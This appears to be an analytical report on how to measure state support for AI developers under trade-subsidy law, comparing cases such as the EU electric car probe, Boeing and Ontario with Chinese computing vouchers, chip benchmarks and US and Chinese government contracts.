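A discount of 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour is worth 3,500 yuan a year for each chip. Over five years it adds up to about 12 per cent of the chip's purchase price, which matters to the operator's profits but wouldn't pay for the data centre. Mistaking the yearly discount for the chip budget would understate that budget by a factor of 43. Because the discount is proportional to consumption, it can still be used to work out how much power the site uses.

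The operator gains less than the full value of the discount because Chinese chips use more electricity. According to the same report, they used 30 to 50 per cent more than Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, to produce the same output. At an ordinary tariff of 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a site that needed 100 megawatts with foreign chips would pay 526 million yuan a year. If the same site needed 140 megawatts with Chinese chips, it would use 1,226 gigawatt-hours and pay 368 million yuan at the discounted tariff of 0.3 yuan. The discount would be worth 368 million yuan, but the operator would save only 158 million by using Chinese chips.

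The US Department of Commerce would count the full 368 million. In the wood mouldings case, it explained that American law allows only three deductions from a subsidy: application fees and similar payments, losses from late payment, and export taxes meant to offset the subsidy. The cost of running chips that use more electricity isn't among them. That is reasonable for setting a duty, but the smaller number is a better measure of how much computing the province has paid for, since most of the discount makes up for the chips' higher electricity use.

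It also isn't obvious who keeps the money. If a data centre company gets the discount and rents its servers to an AI developer, competition may force it to lower the rent. The European Commission faced a similar question about Chinese payments to carmakers that were meant to make electric cars cheaper for buyers. Lexaris records that the payments formally ended in December 2022, and that prices then stayed level or fell instead of rising. The Commission concluded that the carmakers had been keeping the money. That test is suggestive at best, since fierce competition could have pushed car prices down at the same time. Rents for AI servers also change quickly, so comparing them before and after a power discount would be no more reliable.

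### American tariffs and federal land

American disputes about electricity tariffs for data centres mostly concern costs that could fall on other customers. When a utility builds power stations and lines for a data centre that later closes or uses less electricity than it promised, households and other firms may have to cover the cost. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered new data centres above 25 megawatts in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

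Louisiana regulators approved three gas power stations in August 2025, mainly to supply Meta's Hyperion data centre. Consumer groups objected that Meta's contract lasts 15 years but the power stations could run for 30 or more.

If other customers do end up paying, Meta gains, but an investigator might not find a subsidy under trade law. Entergy, the utility, is a private company, and approving its plans is not the same as ordering it to sell cheaply. The investigator would need evidence that the regulator directed the low price, the kind of evidence required in the Hynix case. A state-owned supplier such as the Tennessee Valley Authority is easier to investigate, because the investigator could compare what xAI pays with what the authority charges other customers of similar size without that evidence.

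The federal government can also offer its own land. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres and new power plants. Rents for private industrial land nearby would provide a domestic benchmark. Cheap rent is probably the least valuable part of the offer, however. A developer that leased 200 hectares at 2,000 dollars a hectare below the annual market rent would save 400,000 dollars a year.

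If a site's existing power lines and quicker permits let a developer start using 2 billion dollars' worth of chips six months earlier, the developer saves 80 million dollars in financing costs at 8 per cent a year. The SCM Agreement's list of financial contributions doesn't include quick permits, so a subsidy calculation would probably miss most of the advantage.

### Tax that the state doesn't collect

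The SCM Agreement counts tax relief as a financial contribution when a government gives up revenue that is "otherwise due". Countries may tax as much or as little as they like, so a country with no corporate tax isn't subsidising every firm in it. Tax relief therefore has to be compared with the country's own ordinary rules, as the Appellate Body said in 2000 in a dispute about American tax breaks for exporters.

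The difficulty is deciding what the ordinary rule is. In the Boeing dispute, which the Appellate Body decided in 2012, it first identified how the state taxed the firm, then how it taxed comparable income of firms in a comparable situation, and then asked whether the first was more generous. Washington state taxed the revenue of aircraft makers at 0.2904 per cent and that of other manufacturers at 0.484 per cent. On sales of 10 billion dollars the difference is about 19 million dollars a year:

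subsidy amount = tax base × (ordinary rate − rate applied)

For American data centres, the biggest relief is usually from state sales tax on servers. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, exempts operators that meet certain conditions, generally investing at least 150 million dollars and creating 50 well-paid jobs. The state legislature's audit commission put the exemption's value at 928 million dollars in the 2023 fiscal year. In northern Virginia the tax is 6 per cent, so an exempt company that buys 2 billion dollars' worth of servers saves 120 million, and saves again each time it replaces them.

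A defender of the exemption could argue that it is not a subsidy, because Virginia also exempts machinery that factories use in production. The amount forgone is zero if the comparable taxpayer is a factory, but the full 120 million dollars if it is an insurance company buying servers for its offices. The second comparison seems better, since a data centre sells services and makes no goods, but an AI developer might reply that it produces something with its machines as a factory does. Either way, the exemption adds nothing to gross state funding, because the state pays nothing out. An analyst who has already counted 2 billion dollars of spending on servers shouldn't add the 120 million to it.

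Relief from income tax is worth less to most young developers. China taxes certified high-technology companies at 15 per cent instead of 25, which saves a firm with 1 billion yuan of taxable profit 100 million a year. But as the European Commission pointed out in the electric car case, the lower rate helps only companies with taxable income. An AI developer that makes a loss gets nothing from it that year. The same certificate may be worth a great deal to Alibaba or Tencent, so an analyst should look at the profits of the company that owns the data centre.

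India's February 2026 budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services around the world from data centres in India. The holiday's value is harder to determine because India normally taxes a foreign company only on profits connected with its business there, and it is debatable whether renting servers in an Indian building creates such a connection. If it does, and 100 million dollars of a company's annual profit would otherwise be taxable in India, the holiday is worth 35 million dollars a year at the 35 per cent rate for foreign companies. If it doesn't, India has given up no tax that was otherwise due, and the company has gained only certainty that it won't be taxed.

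## Chips and computing time supplied cheaply

Chips are usually the largest cost of an AI data centre, so a discount on them could be worth far more to a developer than cheap land or electricity. The closest precedent is the EU's electric car case, where cheap batteries accounted for more than half of the duties on Geely and Tesla.

### How the Commission priced a battery

The European Commission first had to show that Chinese battery makers were acting for the state. It found that CATL, the largest of them, charged higher prices and earned higher profits abroad than in China, and concluded that government policy had forced the company to supply Chinese carmakers cheaply. China's government replied that strong competition kept prices low at home. The profit figures were consistent with either explanation, so the Commission relied heavily on policy documents and on China's refusal to supply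 information.

Geely asked the Commission to leave out batteries from suppliers with no links to the state. The Commission refused because it believed every battery maker in China worked under the same policies and prices.

For the same reason, the Commission rejected Chinese prices as a benchmark. Government plans had called for cheaper batteries, and figures from the data provider BMI showed that Chinese factories made far more battery cells than Chinese customers needed, with a surplus of 43 per cent during the investigation period, from October 2022 to September 2023. The Commission blamed the overproduction on government intervention and argued that it had pushed cheap batteries onto foreign markets.

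The Commission first used average prices in the rest of the world. After several carmakers challenged its calculations, it went back to BMI's data and decided that Chinese exports had distorted prices in Europe and North America too. Local production there fell short of demand, with a deficit of around 300 per cent in Europe and 200 per cent in North America, and Chinese batteries filled the gap. Nickel-manganese-cobalt batteries, a common type, cost 130 to 134 dollars per kilowatt-hour in both regions. In the Asia-Pacific region excluding China, the deficit was only 9 per cent and prices were higher.

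The Commission therefore chose Asia-Pacific prices, without China, as its benchmark. For the last quarter of 2022 it used them unchanged, because the region had a surplus that year. In 2023 the region had a deficit of 21 per cent, which the Commission thought had affected prices. For the first three quarters of 2023 it therefore adjusted them by 12 per cent, the average gap between Asia-Pacific and Chinese prices at the end of 2022. The reasoning implies that the adjustment was upward.

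It then compared the benchmark with what each carmaker had paid per kilowatt-hour, using separate prices for the two main battery types and adding delivery costs where the carmaker had paid them.

| Company | Input valued | Subsidy rate for the input | Total duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (Shanghai) | Batteries | 4.35% | 7.8% |
| BYD | Lithium iron phosphate | 7.2% | 17.0% |
| Geely | Batteries | 9.62% | 18.8% |
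| SAIC | Batteries | 12.60% | 35.3% |

The Commission based SAIC's rate on Geely's purchases because it could not verify SAIC's own figures. BYD makes its own batteries, so the Commission instead valued the lithium iron phosphate that BYD bought to make them.

Tesla objected that BMI's data didn't show prices falling as Chinese imports rose. The Commission answered that prices were lowest in the two regions with the largest deficits. This comparison is weak evidence for the Commission's conclusion because it covers only three regions, and European buyers might have paid less because they ordered more or wanted different cells.

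Tesla also argued that the Commission should have added the 12 per cent to Chinese prices instead of Asia-Pacific ones. Suppose a battery costs 110 dollars per kilowatt-hour in China and 140 in the rest of Asia. Tesla's method gives a benchmark of about 123 dollars, and the Commission's gives about 157. On a 60 kilowatt-hour battery bought at the Chinese price, the subsidy is 792 dollars under Tesla's method and 2,808 under the Commission's. The Commission replied that subsidised Chinese prices were no basis for an adjustment. But the 12 per cent is a gap between Asian and Chinese prices, so the Commission's own figure already relied on a Chinese price.

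### Why AI chips have no clean benchmark

The Commission was dealing with a glut of batteries, but China is short of AI chips. According to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026), Huawei had sold out of the chip by August 2026, and domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. An investigator therefore has little reason to think that Chinese exports have lowered AI chip prices in Europe or America.

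American subsidy rules accept a world price as a benchmark only if buyers in the country could reasonably expect to get it, and Chinese buyers can't freely buy chips at the foreign price. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) describes how American export controls first held up sales of the H200 in China, and how Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips by the time President Trump had agreed to the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Because both governments have interfered, an undistorted price is even harder to estimate than it was for steel.

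Quality is just as hard to deal with. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX beat the H200 on selected measures, but that competition also depends on software and on how well many chips work together. A simple correction would be

benchmark price = price of the foreign chip × relative performance

AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) relays a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek is ordering 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for 2.56 billion dollars, or 16,000 dollars each. It gives a price of 15,000 to 25,000 dollars for Nvidia's H20, the weaker chip designed for China. The table uses the midpoint of that range for the H20, an assumed price of 30,000 dollars for the H200, and the chips' published specifications.

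| Foreign chip | Measure | Huawei chip's relative performance | Benchmark price | Subsidy on the whole order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Calculations per second | 3.4 | $68,000 | $8.3 billion |
| H20 | Speed of memory | 1.0 | $20,000 | $640 million |
| H200 | Calculations per second | 0.5 | $15,000 | None |
| H200 | Speed of memory | 0.83 | $25,000 | $1.4 billion |

The first row is the least plausible, because Nvidia cut the H20's calculating speed to comply with export controls, which makes each calculation on it expensive. But the subsidy in the other rows ranges from zero to 1.4 billion dollars, and an investigator could defend any of those figures. DeepSeek's bill is 2.56 billion dollars in every row, so the reported number of chips is much more useful for compute accounting than the subsidy.

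Chip prices also change fast. China's spending on imported integrated circuits rose by 58 per cent in the first seven months of 2026 while the volume rose by around 8 per cent, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. The average price therefore rose by about 46 per cent. This figure covers all kinds of chip and partly reflects a jump in memory prices, but a benchmark price from the previous year could be far too low.

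Because world production of lithium iron phosphate is concentrated in China, the Commission used Chinese export prices as the benchmark for BYD. China's government objected that exports were small and that the buyers didn't necessarily make car batteries. The objection would be stronger for AI chips, since Huawei has little reason to export a chip that has sold out at home.

Under American rules, when no market price is usable, investigators check whether the seller's price follows market principles, for example whether it covers the seller's costs and a normal profit. If a chip costs 90,000 yuan to develop and make, and a normal mark-up is 25 per cent, the benchmark is 112,500 yuan. Huawei doesn't publish its cost per chip, and state support may already have lowered it.

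Some developers also buy chips from companies in their own group. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, supplies Alibaba's data centres, and the group can set the internal price at any level. The Commission had the same problem with Geely's purchases from related battery suppliers, and replaced those prices with what Geely paid unrelated suppliers for similar batteries. For T-Head, an analyst could look for the prices it charges outside customers.

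### Tracing a chipmaker's subsidy to the buyer

China has supported chipmakers heavily, partly by buying their shares through the national chip funds. A developer that buys the chips may gain from this even if it has never dealt with an official. In the 2004 lumber dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an investigator must show, not assume, that a subsidy on an input reaches an unrelated buyer that negotiates its own price.

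Suppose a chipmaker gets subsidies worth 2 billion yuan a year and makes 200,000 chips a year, which works out to 10,000 yuan per chip. If it charges 4,000 yuan less per chip than it would without the subsidies, a developer that buys 50,000 chips gains 200 million yuan. The chipmaker keeps the remaining 300 million yuan of the subsidy on those chips.

Outsiders can't see the 4,000 yuan figure. A chipmaker that has sold out has no commercial reason to cut its price, so the current shortage suggests that little of the subsidy reaches buyers through lower prices. The subsidy could still help them by paying for more production. If it lets the chipmaker produce an extra 50,000 chips and sell them at the full market price, the measured subsidy to developers is zero, even though China has 50,000 more chips.

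The European Commission doesn't trace subsidy money between companies in the same group. It told SAIC that related companies can move money among themselves, so it only had to allocate the subsidies properly across the group. Under this approach, a subsidy to T-Head would count as a subsidy to Alibaba, but a subsidy to Huawei would have to be traced to DeepSeek before any of it counted as DeepSeek's.

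American law has a rough test for whether tracing is worthwhile. The US Commerce Department multiplies the subsidy rate on the input by the input's share of production costs. It presumes a significant effect if the result is above 5 per cent, and none if it is below 1 per cent. If chips carry a 10 per cent subsidy and make up 60 per cent of the cost of computing time, the result is 6 per cent. For a car in which chips with the same subsidy make up 2 per cent of the cost, the result is 0.2 per cent. The test applies to goods, so an analyst could use it only as a guide for a developer that sells services.

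### Computing vouchers

Chinese cities and provinces also help developers that rent chips instead of buying them, by issuing computing vouchers that pay part of the bill for computing time. China's central planning agency encouraged the vouchers after a meeting in December 2023, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. Tom's Hardware's *China provides 'computing vouchers' for AI startups to train large language models* put the value of early city vouchers at $140,000 to $280,000.

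Later schemes differ a good deal. A guide by the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau (2025) gives the Shenzhen terms, and the Shanghai government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) gives those for Shanghai. The Beijing Youth Daily's *Beijing issues "computing innovation vouchers" for the first time* (2026) describes Beijing's scheme, and Xu's *Three subsidy vouchers to fuel AI research* (2026) gives the Jiangsu terms.

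| Issuer | Largest share of the bill | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 30% | 600 million yuan for the whole scheme |
| Shenzhen, October 2025 | 50%, or 60% for companies less than a year old | 10 million yuan a year per user |
| Beijing, September 2026 | 25% | 200,000 yuan a year per company, or 500,000 in recognised incubators |
| Jiangsu province, October 2026 | 50% | 5 million yuan per user |

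In July 2026 Shanghai offered much larger sums, up to 40 million yuan, to companies that rent computing power for industrial AI (Yicai Global, 2026).

GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) gives a total of 1 billion yuan, but the city's own figure is 600 million. The 2025 policy also set aside 300 million yuan for model vouchers, which pay for access to existing AI models, and 100 million for data vouchers. The higher figure probably covers all three types, since they add up to exactly 1 billion.

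A voucher is a grant, so the subsidy amount equals gross state funding and the analyst needs no benchmark. This is true whether the cash goes to the provider or the buyer. Under rules from the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, the provider deducts a computing voucher from the buyer's bill and then claims the money from the city, while the city pays model vouchers to the buyer.

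As with a power discount, the developer may not keep the full value of a voucher. Suppose a provider charges 10 million yuan for a job and a city voucher covers half. If the provider raises its price to 12 million in response, the city and the developer each pay 6 million. Of the city's 6 million, the developer saves 4 million and the provider gains 2 million.

Vouchers leave unusually good records, and a verifier who obtained them would learn much more than the size of the subsidy. The Shenzhen bureau's 2025 guide for providers requires a provider to have at least 300 petaflops of computing power, roughly 300 H200-class chips, and a system that logs usage. To claim the money, the provider must submit invoices, bank records, evidence of the computing work and interim results from the AI model, and agree to an audit, according to the bureau's 2026 redemption guide. It can't have ownership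 ties to the customer.

A single voucher is small next to the cost of a leading model. Suppose a developer uses a 10 million yuan voucher, adds 10 million of its own, and rents chips at 12 yuan an hour. That pays for about 770 chips for 90 days. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, together they perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a large model from 2025, took 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about six times as many. Shenzhen's whole programme is worth 500 million yuan a year, according to News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*. If users match that sum, the total pays for about 9,500 chips running all year at the same price.

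### State-run computing centres

When a state-run centre sells computing time at a discount, the subsidy is the discount rather than a grant, so the analyst again needs a benchmark price to measure it.

Tom's Hardware reported discounts of 40 to 50 per cent for AI companies at government-run data centres in China, with strict conditions on who could use them. If a developer rents 1,000 chips for 90 days at 6.6 yuan per chip per hour when the market price is 12, it saves about 11.7 million yuan.

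But 12 yuan may be the wrong benchmark. Luong notes that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, the provinces that cut electricity bills for domestic chips, were only 20 to 30 per cent busy. A private owner with that many idle chips would cut its prices too, because an unused hour earns nothing. The best benchmark is the price private centres charge for similar chips in similar places, and it could show that much of the discount isn't a subsidy.

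If a city spends 1 billion yuan on a computing centre, gross state funding is 1 billion yuan even if the centre sells its time at market prices. An analyst who has counted that billion shouldn't add vouchers that developers spend there, because the city is partly paying itself when it redeems them.

China plans to combine its computing resources into a national grid that works like a public utility, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). If any company could buy from the grid on the same terms, the Chinese government could argue that cheap computing was no more specific than a low electricity tariff. Investigators might then find no subsidy to AI developers, even if the state had paid for most of the grid.

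### Public computing in Europe, the United States and India

The European Union and its member states jointly pay for supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Its "AI factories" give start-ups and small companies free computing time for AI projects. At an assumed market price of 2.50 euros per chip-hour, a company that gets 50,000 chip-hours receives a subsidy of 125,000 euros. Gross state funding includes the cost of the machines, such as JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost around 500 million euros, including several years of operation. Scientists use most of JUPITER's computing time, so counting its full cost as support for AI companies would greatly overstate that support.

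In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free access to computing, data and AI models. Companies donated part of this, including 30 million dollars' worth of technology and services from Nvidia and 20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Microsoft's credits are private support even when researchers use them on a federal programme, so they don't belong in gross state funding. A trade investigator would also have little interest in a university laboratory that sells nothing, though its computing work would still count in compute accounting.

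India's scheme is the easiest to measure. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years, including roughly 46 billion for computing. It invited private data centre companies to bid to supply AI chips by the hour, and it pays up to 40 per cent of the price for eligible users. At the full rate, if the winning bid for a chip is 110 rupees an hour, the developer pays 66 and the government pays 44. The competing bids provide a domestic market price, which is hard to find for Chinese chips. This price is imperfect because a large state scheme can influence what providers charge, but an analyst can see what several private companies were willing to accept for the same service.

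## Government contracts

A government can also support an AI developer by paying it too much for its products. Under Article 14(d) of the SCM Agreement, a purchase confers a benefit only if the state pays "more than adequate remuneration", meaning more than the supplier would have got on the market. The formula for state supplies is therefore reversed:

subsidy amount = quantity × (price the state pays − benchmark price)

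If a ministry rents 10 million chip-hours at 15 yuan each when other customers pay 12, the subsidy amount is 30 million yuan and gross state funding is 150 million. The benchmark here is the price other customers pay for the same chips, but governments often buy things that nobody else buys, which makes a benchmark harder to find. In the two leading WTO disputes about purchases, the Appellate Body had too few established facts to decide whether some or all of the contracts were subsidies.

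### Ontario's wind and solar contracts

In 2009 the Canadian province of Ontario began offering wind and solar producers guaranteed prices for 20 years. Producers had to use a minimum share of domestic equipment, so Japan and the European Union complained that the contracts were prohibited subsidies. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled on both complaints, DS412 and DS426, in *Canada* (2013).

Japan argued that the contracts financed producers, because the agency that paid never took possession of the electricity. The Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that a second public body carried the electricity through its grid, so the province as a whole was buying a good.

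The Appellate Body then had to decide which market's prices to compare with the contract prices. Ontario paid at least 13.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for wind power, while the average wholesale price for electricity from other sources was about 7.1 cents in 2010. Japan and the EU argued that wind and solar producers couldn't have survived in Ontario's electricity market without the contracts, and that this alone proved a benefit.

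The Appellate Body replied that this was the wrong market. Households get the same electricity however it is generated, but wind and solar producers can't compete with gas or nuclear plants because their costs are so different. They had customers only because Ontario had decided that some of its electricity should come from wind and sun. According to the Appellate Body, a government doesn't subsidise anyone merely by creating a market in this way. The right benchmark was therefore what wind producers would get in a competitive market for wind power, and what solar producers would get in one for solar power.

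Evidence did exist for wind, because Ontario had bought wind power through competitive bidding in 2004, 2005 and 2008, at 8 to 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table applies the possible benchmarks to a hypothetical 100-megawatt wind farm that produces 263 gigawatt-hours a year and sells at 13.5 cents.

| Benchmark | Price per kilowatt-hour | Subsidy amount per year (Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
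| Average wholesale price, other sources | 7.1 cents | 16.8 million |
| Wind, lowest price from bidding | 8 cents | 14.5 million |
| Wind, highest price from bidding | 11 cents | 6.6 million |
| Wind, Ontario's own estimate of costs and a fair return, if accurate | 13.5 cents | None |

The Appellate Body thought the bidding prices pointed towards a benefit, but it made no finding. The parties had mostly argued about the general electricity market, and nobody had checked whether the earlier projects were similar enough in size and date. Solar power, which earned between 44.3 and 80.2 cents, had no earlier bidding contracts for comparison. Canada still lost the case because its domestic equipment rule broke other WTO rules.

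The United States had warned that every subsidy reflects a policy choice, so a benchmark that accepts the government's choices could make subsidies impossible to find. Charnovitz and Fischer, in *Canada–Renewable Energy* (2015), identify the Appellate Body's deference to policy as the most notable part of the ruling. Rubini objects in *The Wide and the Narrow Gate* that the ruling put some clean energy subsidies beyond the reach of WTO law. Even under the ruling, support for firms in an existing market can be a subsidy.

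If a Chinese ministry decides to buy only Chinese language models, China's government could argue that it has created a separate market for them. But private companies in China already buy the same models, so the price they pay can serve as a benchmark. The argument would be stronger for a model built to run on a secret military network, because that model would have no private customers.

### Boeing's research contracts

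DS353, the European Union's complaint about American support for Boeing, concerned research that NASA and the US Defense Department had paid the company to do. The EU believed this research also helped Boeing to build airliners. *Article 21.5 DSU Appellate Body Report* (Hillman and Reynolds, 2020) traces how WTO panels and the Appellate Body classified three types of agreement.

| Agreement | Who paid | Who could use the data | Original panel | Appellate Body, 2012 |
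|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA contracts | NASA, which also lent facilities and staff | Usually both, with five years of exclusive use for Boeing in some programmes | Transfer of funds | Similar to a joint venture, and a subsidy |
| Defense "assistance instruments" | The department and Boeing | Boeing exclusively, for a negotiated period | Transfer of funds | Similar to a joint venture, and a subsidy |
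| Defense procurement contracts | The department, which covered costs plus a fee | The department, without limits | Purchase of services | No ruling |

Boeing kept the patents under all three, while the government could use the inventions free of charge for its own purposes.

The classification mattered because the WTO treaty doesn't mention purchases of services. Under Article 1.1(a)(1)(iii), a financial contribution exists when a government "provides goods or services other than general infrastructure, or purchases goods". The United States argued that the research contracts were purchases of services and therefore couldn't be subsidies, according to a legal summary on Mondaq (2011). The original panel agreed that the treaty excludes purchases of services, partly because the negotiators had removed them from earlier drafts. It then asked whether each type of agreement mainly benefited the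 government or Boeing, and found that only the Defense procurement contracts were purchases of services.

In 2012 the Appellate Body rejected that test and declared the panel's reading of the treaty moot, so it neither confirmed nor closed the gap. The EU challenged the Defense procurement contracts again in the next round. The new panel also called them purchases of services but avoided deciding whether the treaty covers such purchases, finding that even if it did, Boeing had received no benefit. In 2019 the Appellate Body faulted this analysis but said it had too few facts to decide the issue itself. Hillman and Reynolds point out that 15 years of litigation never established whether the contracts were subsidies.

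The drafting history suggests that the negotiators deliberately left purchases of services out of the subsidy rules. But if this gap is as wide as the original panel thought, a government could pay a company 50 million dollars for a study worth 5 million without breaking the rules, although overpaying for a good such as steel would break them.

### What the research was worth to Boeing

Neven and Sykes (2014) consider the argument over classification a distraction. They think the main question is whether the mix of money, facilities and intellectual property overcompensated Boeing for its work. As a formula, this is

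benefit = payment + value of facilities + value of rights kept − market price of the research

Suppose a government pays a company 108 million dollars for research, lends it facilities whose use is worth 10 million, and lets it keep the resulting patents, worth 30 million. If a private customer would have paid 108 million and kept the patents, the benefit to the company is 40 million. If the patents turn out to have no commercial use, the benefit is 10 million.

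The two sides disagreed mainly about the patents. The USTR argued in 2017 that the Defense Department had bought research solely for military needs. The United States added that fewer than one contract in 100 led to a patentable invention with a possible civil use, and that export controls limited what Boeing could do with military technology. The EU replied with a list of patents from Defense research that described uses in airliners. Hillman and Reynolds cite separate evidence that Boeing's civilian patents drew on its military work. Of 172 references to military or mixed-use patents in Boeing's applications from 2002 to 2011, 128 were in applications for civilian patents. These references show that knowledge flowed between the two businesses, but they don't measure its value.

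After losing on the NASA contracts, the United States widened its free licence to cover commercial use. The EU objected that the American government doesn't build airliners and would never use the right. The panel agreed that the change hadn't withdrawn the subsidy.

Estimating the sums was difficult because the Defense Department's research programmes paid many companies. The EU estimated how much the department had spent on each programme and what part of it to attribute to Boeing:

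estimated payment = programme spending × share attributed to the firm

If a programme spends 1 billion dollars, assuming that the firm received 5 per cent of it gives an estimate of 50 million, while assuming 20 per cent gives 200 million. Adding up the firm's individual contracts avoids this guess but misses secret contracts, subcontracts and free use of facilities.

The USTR's *Actionable subsidies found by the WTO Panels (in billions)* lists $2.6 billion for NASA research and $110 million for Defense research. The panel had not estimated the Defense figure, so American officials used the EU's estimates for the three programmes, out of 23, that the panel had found harmful to Airbus.

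The gap was wider in the second round. According to the USTR's press release *In Major Win for the United States*, the EU alleged 10.4 billion dollars of support over six years, or about 1.7 billion a year. The panel faulted only a Washington state tax measure worth 100 to 110 million a year. Most of this difference arose because the panel could reject a programme for reasons other than arithmetic, such as a lack of harm to Airbus. A figure from a WTO ruling can therefore be far below the amount a company received.

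### American contracts with AI developers

In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. In July it made similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, bringing the combined ceiling to 800 million dollars. The department committed only about 2 million dollars to OpenAI at the time of the award, so counting the ceiling as money received would have overstated OpenAI's funding a hundredfold at that point. Payments recorded later are the right measure of gross state funding.

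Lawyers would disagree about these agreements much as they did about Boeing's. If the department is buying research and access to models, the agreements might fall outside the subsidy rules, which have a gap for purchases of services. If a developer shares the costs and keeps valuable rights, the agreements look more like the joint ventures that the Appellate Body treated as subsidies.

Developers publish their prices per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), so an analyst can compare what the department pays for ordinary use with the commercial price. Adapting a model to classified networks has no published price, so the analyst would have to estimate one from costs. Suppose the work takes 100 people one year, at 400,000 dollars each, plus 20 million dollars of computing time. Adding a 10 per cent profit gives a benchmark of 66 million dollars. If the department pays 80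 million, the subsidy is 14 million, but it would be only 3 million if the staff cost 500,000 dollars each.

The value of the rights is also harder to judge than it was for Boeing. The EU's concern was that military research would improve civilian aircraft. Language model developers usually build the commercial product first and then adapt it for the military, though what they learn could still help them win business from banks or hospitals with similar security needs.

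In the civilian contracts, by contrast, the government pays far less than the commercial price. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar for a year, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. If companies pay 30 dollars a month for each user, a department with 50,000 users would normally pay 18 million dollars a year. The developer is giving the state a discount of about that size, so the subsidy is zero. Presumably the developer hopes agencies will keep the product once the offer ends, so the renewal price would be a better test of whether the government overpays.

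To find a developer's real gain, an analyst should subtract the discounts it gives the government from any overpayment it receives on defence work. When the US Commerce Department valued land, it ignored transactions that went against the company. The same approach here would report the 14 million dollars in overpayment and leave out the 18 million in discounts.

### Chinese tenders for models and computing

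Chinese public bodies publish many of their contracts on an official procurement website. The postings can include the price and full terms, so outsiders can learn more about these contracts than about secret bank loans. Competitive tenders also supply the kind of benchmark that the Appellate Body wanted in the Ontario case, if several independent companies bid.

Low bids are common enough to need checking. In 2017 Tencent won a cloud contract from the city of Xiamen by bidding 0.01 yuan, against a budget of almost 5 million. A winning price like that is a poor measure of what the service is worth, and a later contract at 6 million might include some repayment for the first.

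Since January 2026, products made in China have had a 20 per cent price preference over foreign ones in government purchasing. Officials reduce the domestic bid by a fifth when they compare offers, but pay the full price if it wins. A domestic seller can therefore win with a price of up to

foreign price ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 1.25 × foreign price

If a foreign-made server costs 2 million yuan, a ministry could pay as much as 2.5 million for an equivalent Chinese-made one. The subsidy is at most 500,000 yuan, assuming the foreign bid is a fair benchmark. Foreign companies that manufacture in China can also qualify for the preference.

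State-owned companies such as China Mobile buy under separate tender rules. China Mobile's tender for 2024 and 2025 covered nearly 8,000 AI servers for about 19 billion yuan, or roughly 2.4 million each. Servers are goods, so the services gap doesn't apply, but an investigator would still have to show that China Mobile is a public body. If private cloud companies paid 2.2 million yuan for the same server, the subsidy would be about 1.6 billion yuan. It would go to the server and chip makers rather than to an AI developer. At eight chips per server, the order also implies about 64,000 AI chips, an estimate that doesn't require a price benchmark.

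### Access to government data

A contract can also give a developer data that its competitors can't get. Economists including Martin Beraja found that Chinese firms with public security contracts went on to produce more AI products, including commercial ones, and attributed this largely to access to surveillance data. Cheng and Lim read the contracts and question that explanation. A contract between the facial recognition company Yitu and a railway police bureau required Yitu to return all the data and delete its copies. Huawei's contract to run cloud services for the Sichuan provincial government bans keeping copies after the project and sets a penalty of 30 per cent of the contract's value for breaking the data rules.

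Cheng and Lim think the firms' patents rose because government customers paid them to adapt their products. They accept that informal data sharing could still happen, and two contracts can't show what most firms do. The penalty may not deter every firm. It is 6 million yuan on a 20 million yuan contract, so a firm with a 50% chance of being caught would gain on average by keeping data worth more than 3 million.

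If a developer can keep the data, an analyst could value them at the cost of buying or making a substitute. Suppose a commercial supplier charges 0.5 yuan each for 10 million labelled images. The benefit is then at most 5 million yuan, because the developer might have managed with fewer images. Some government records have no substitute, and any figure for them would be a guess.

Yitu also had to hand over the source code it wrote for the police and keep no copy. Boeing kept its patents, so its contracts were worth more to it than the payments alone. Yitu's contract was worth less to it because it gave up the code, and a private customer who demanded the code would probably pay extra for it. An analyst who compared Yitu's price with that of an ordinary software licence could mistake any such extra payment for a subsidy.

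### Early orders and guaranteed demand

A long government contract is valuable because the supplier can plan around it and borrow against it. Private customers also sign long contracts, so the benchmark should be a private contract of the same length. The Appellate Body made this point about Ontario's 20-year contracts.

Long-term customers usually pay less per hour for computing. Suppose chips rent for 12 yuan an hour on demand and 8 yuan on a three-year contract. If a city commits to 5,000 chips for three years at the on-demand price, it pays 526 million yuan a year, 175 million more than at the contract rate. That excess is a subsidy, but it would not appear in a comparison with the on-demand rate.

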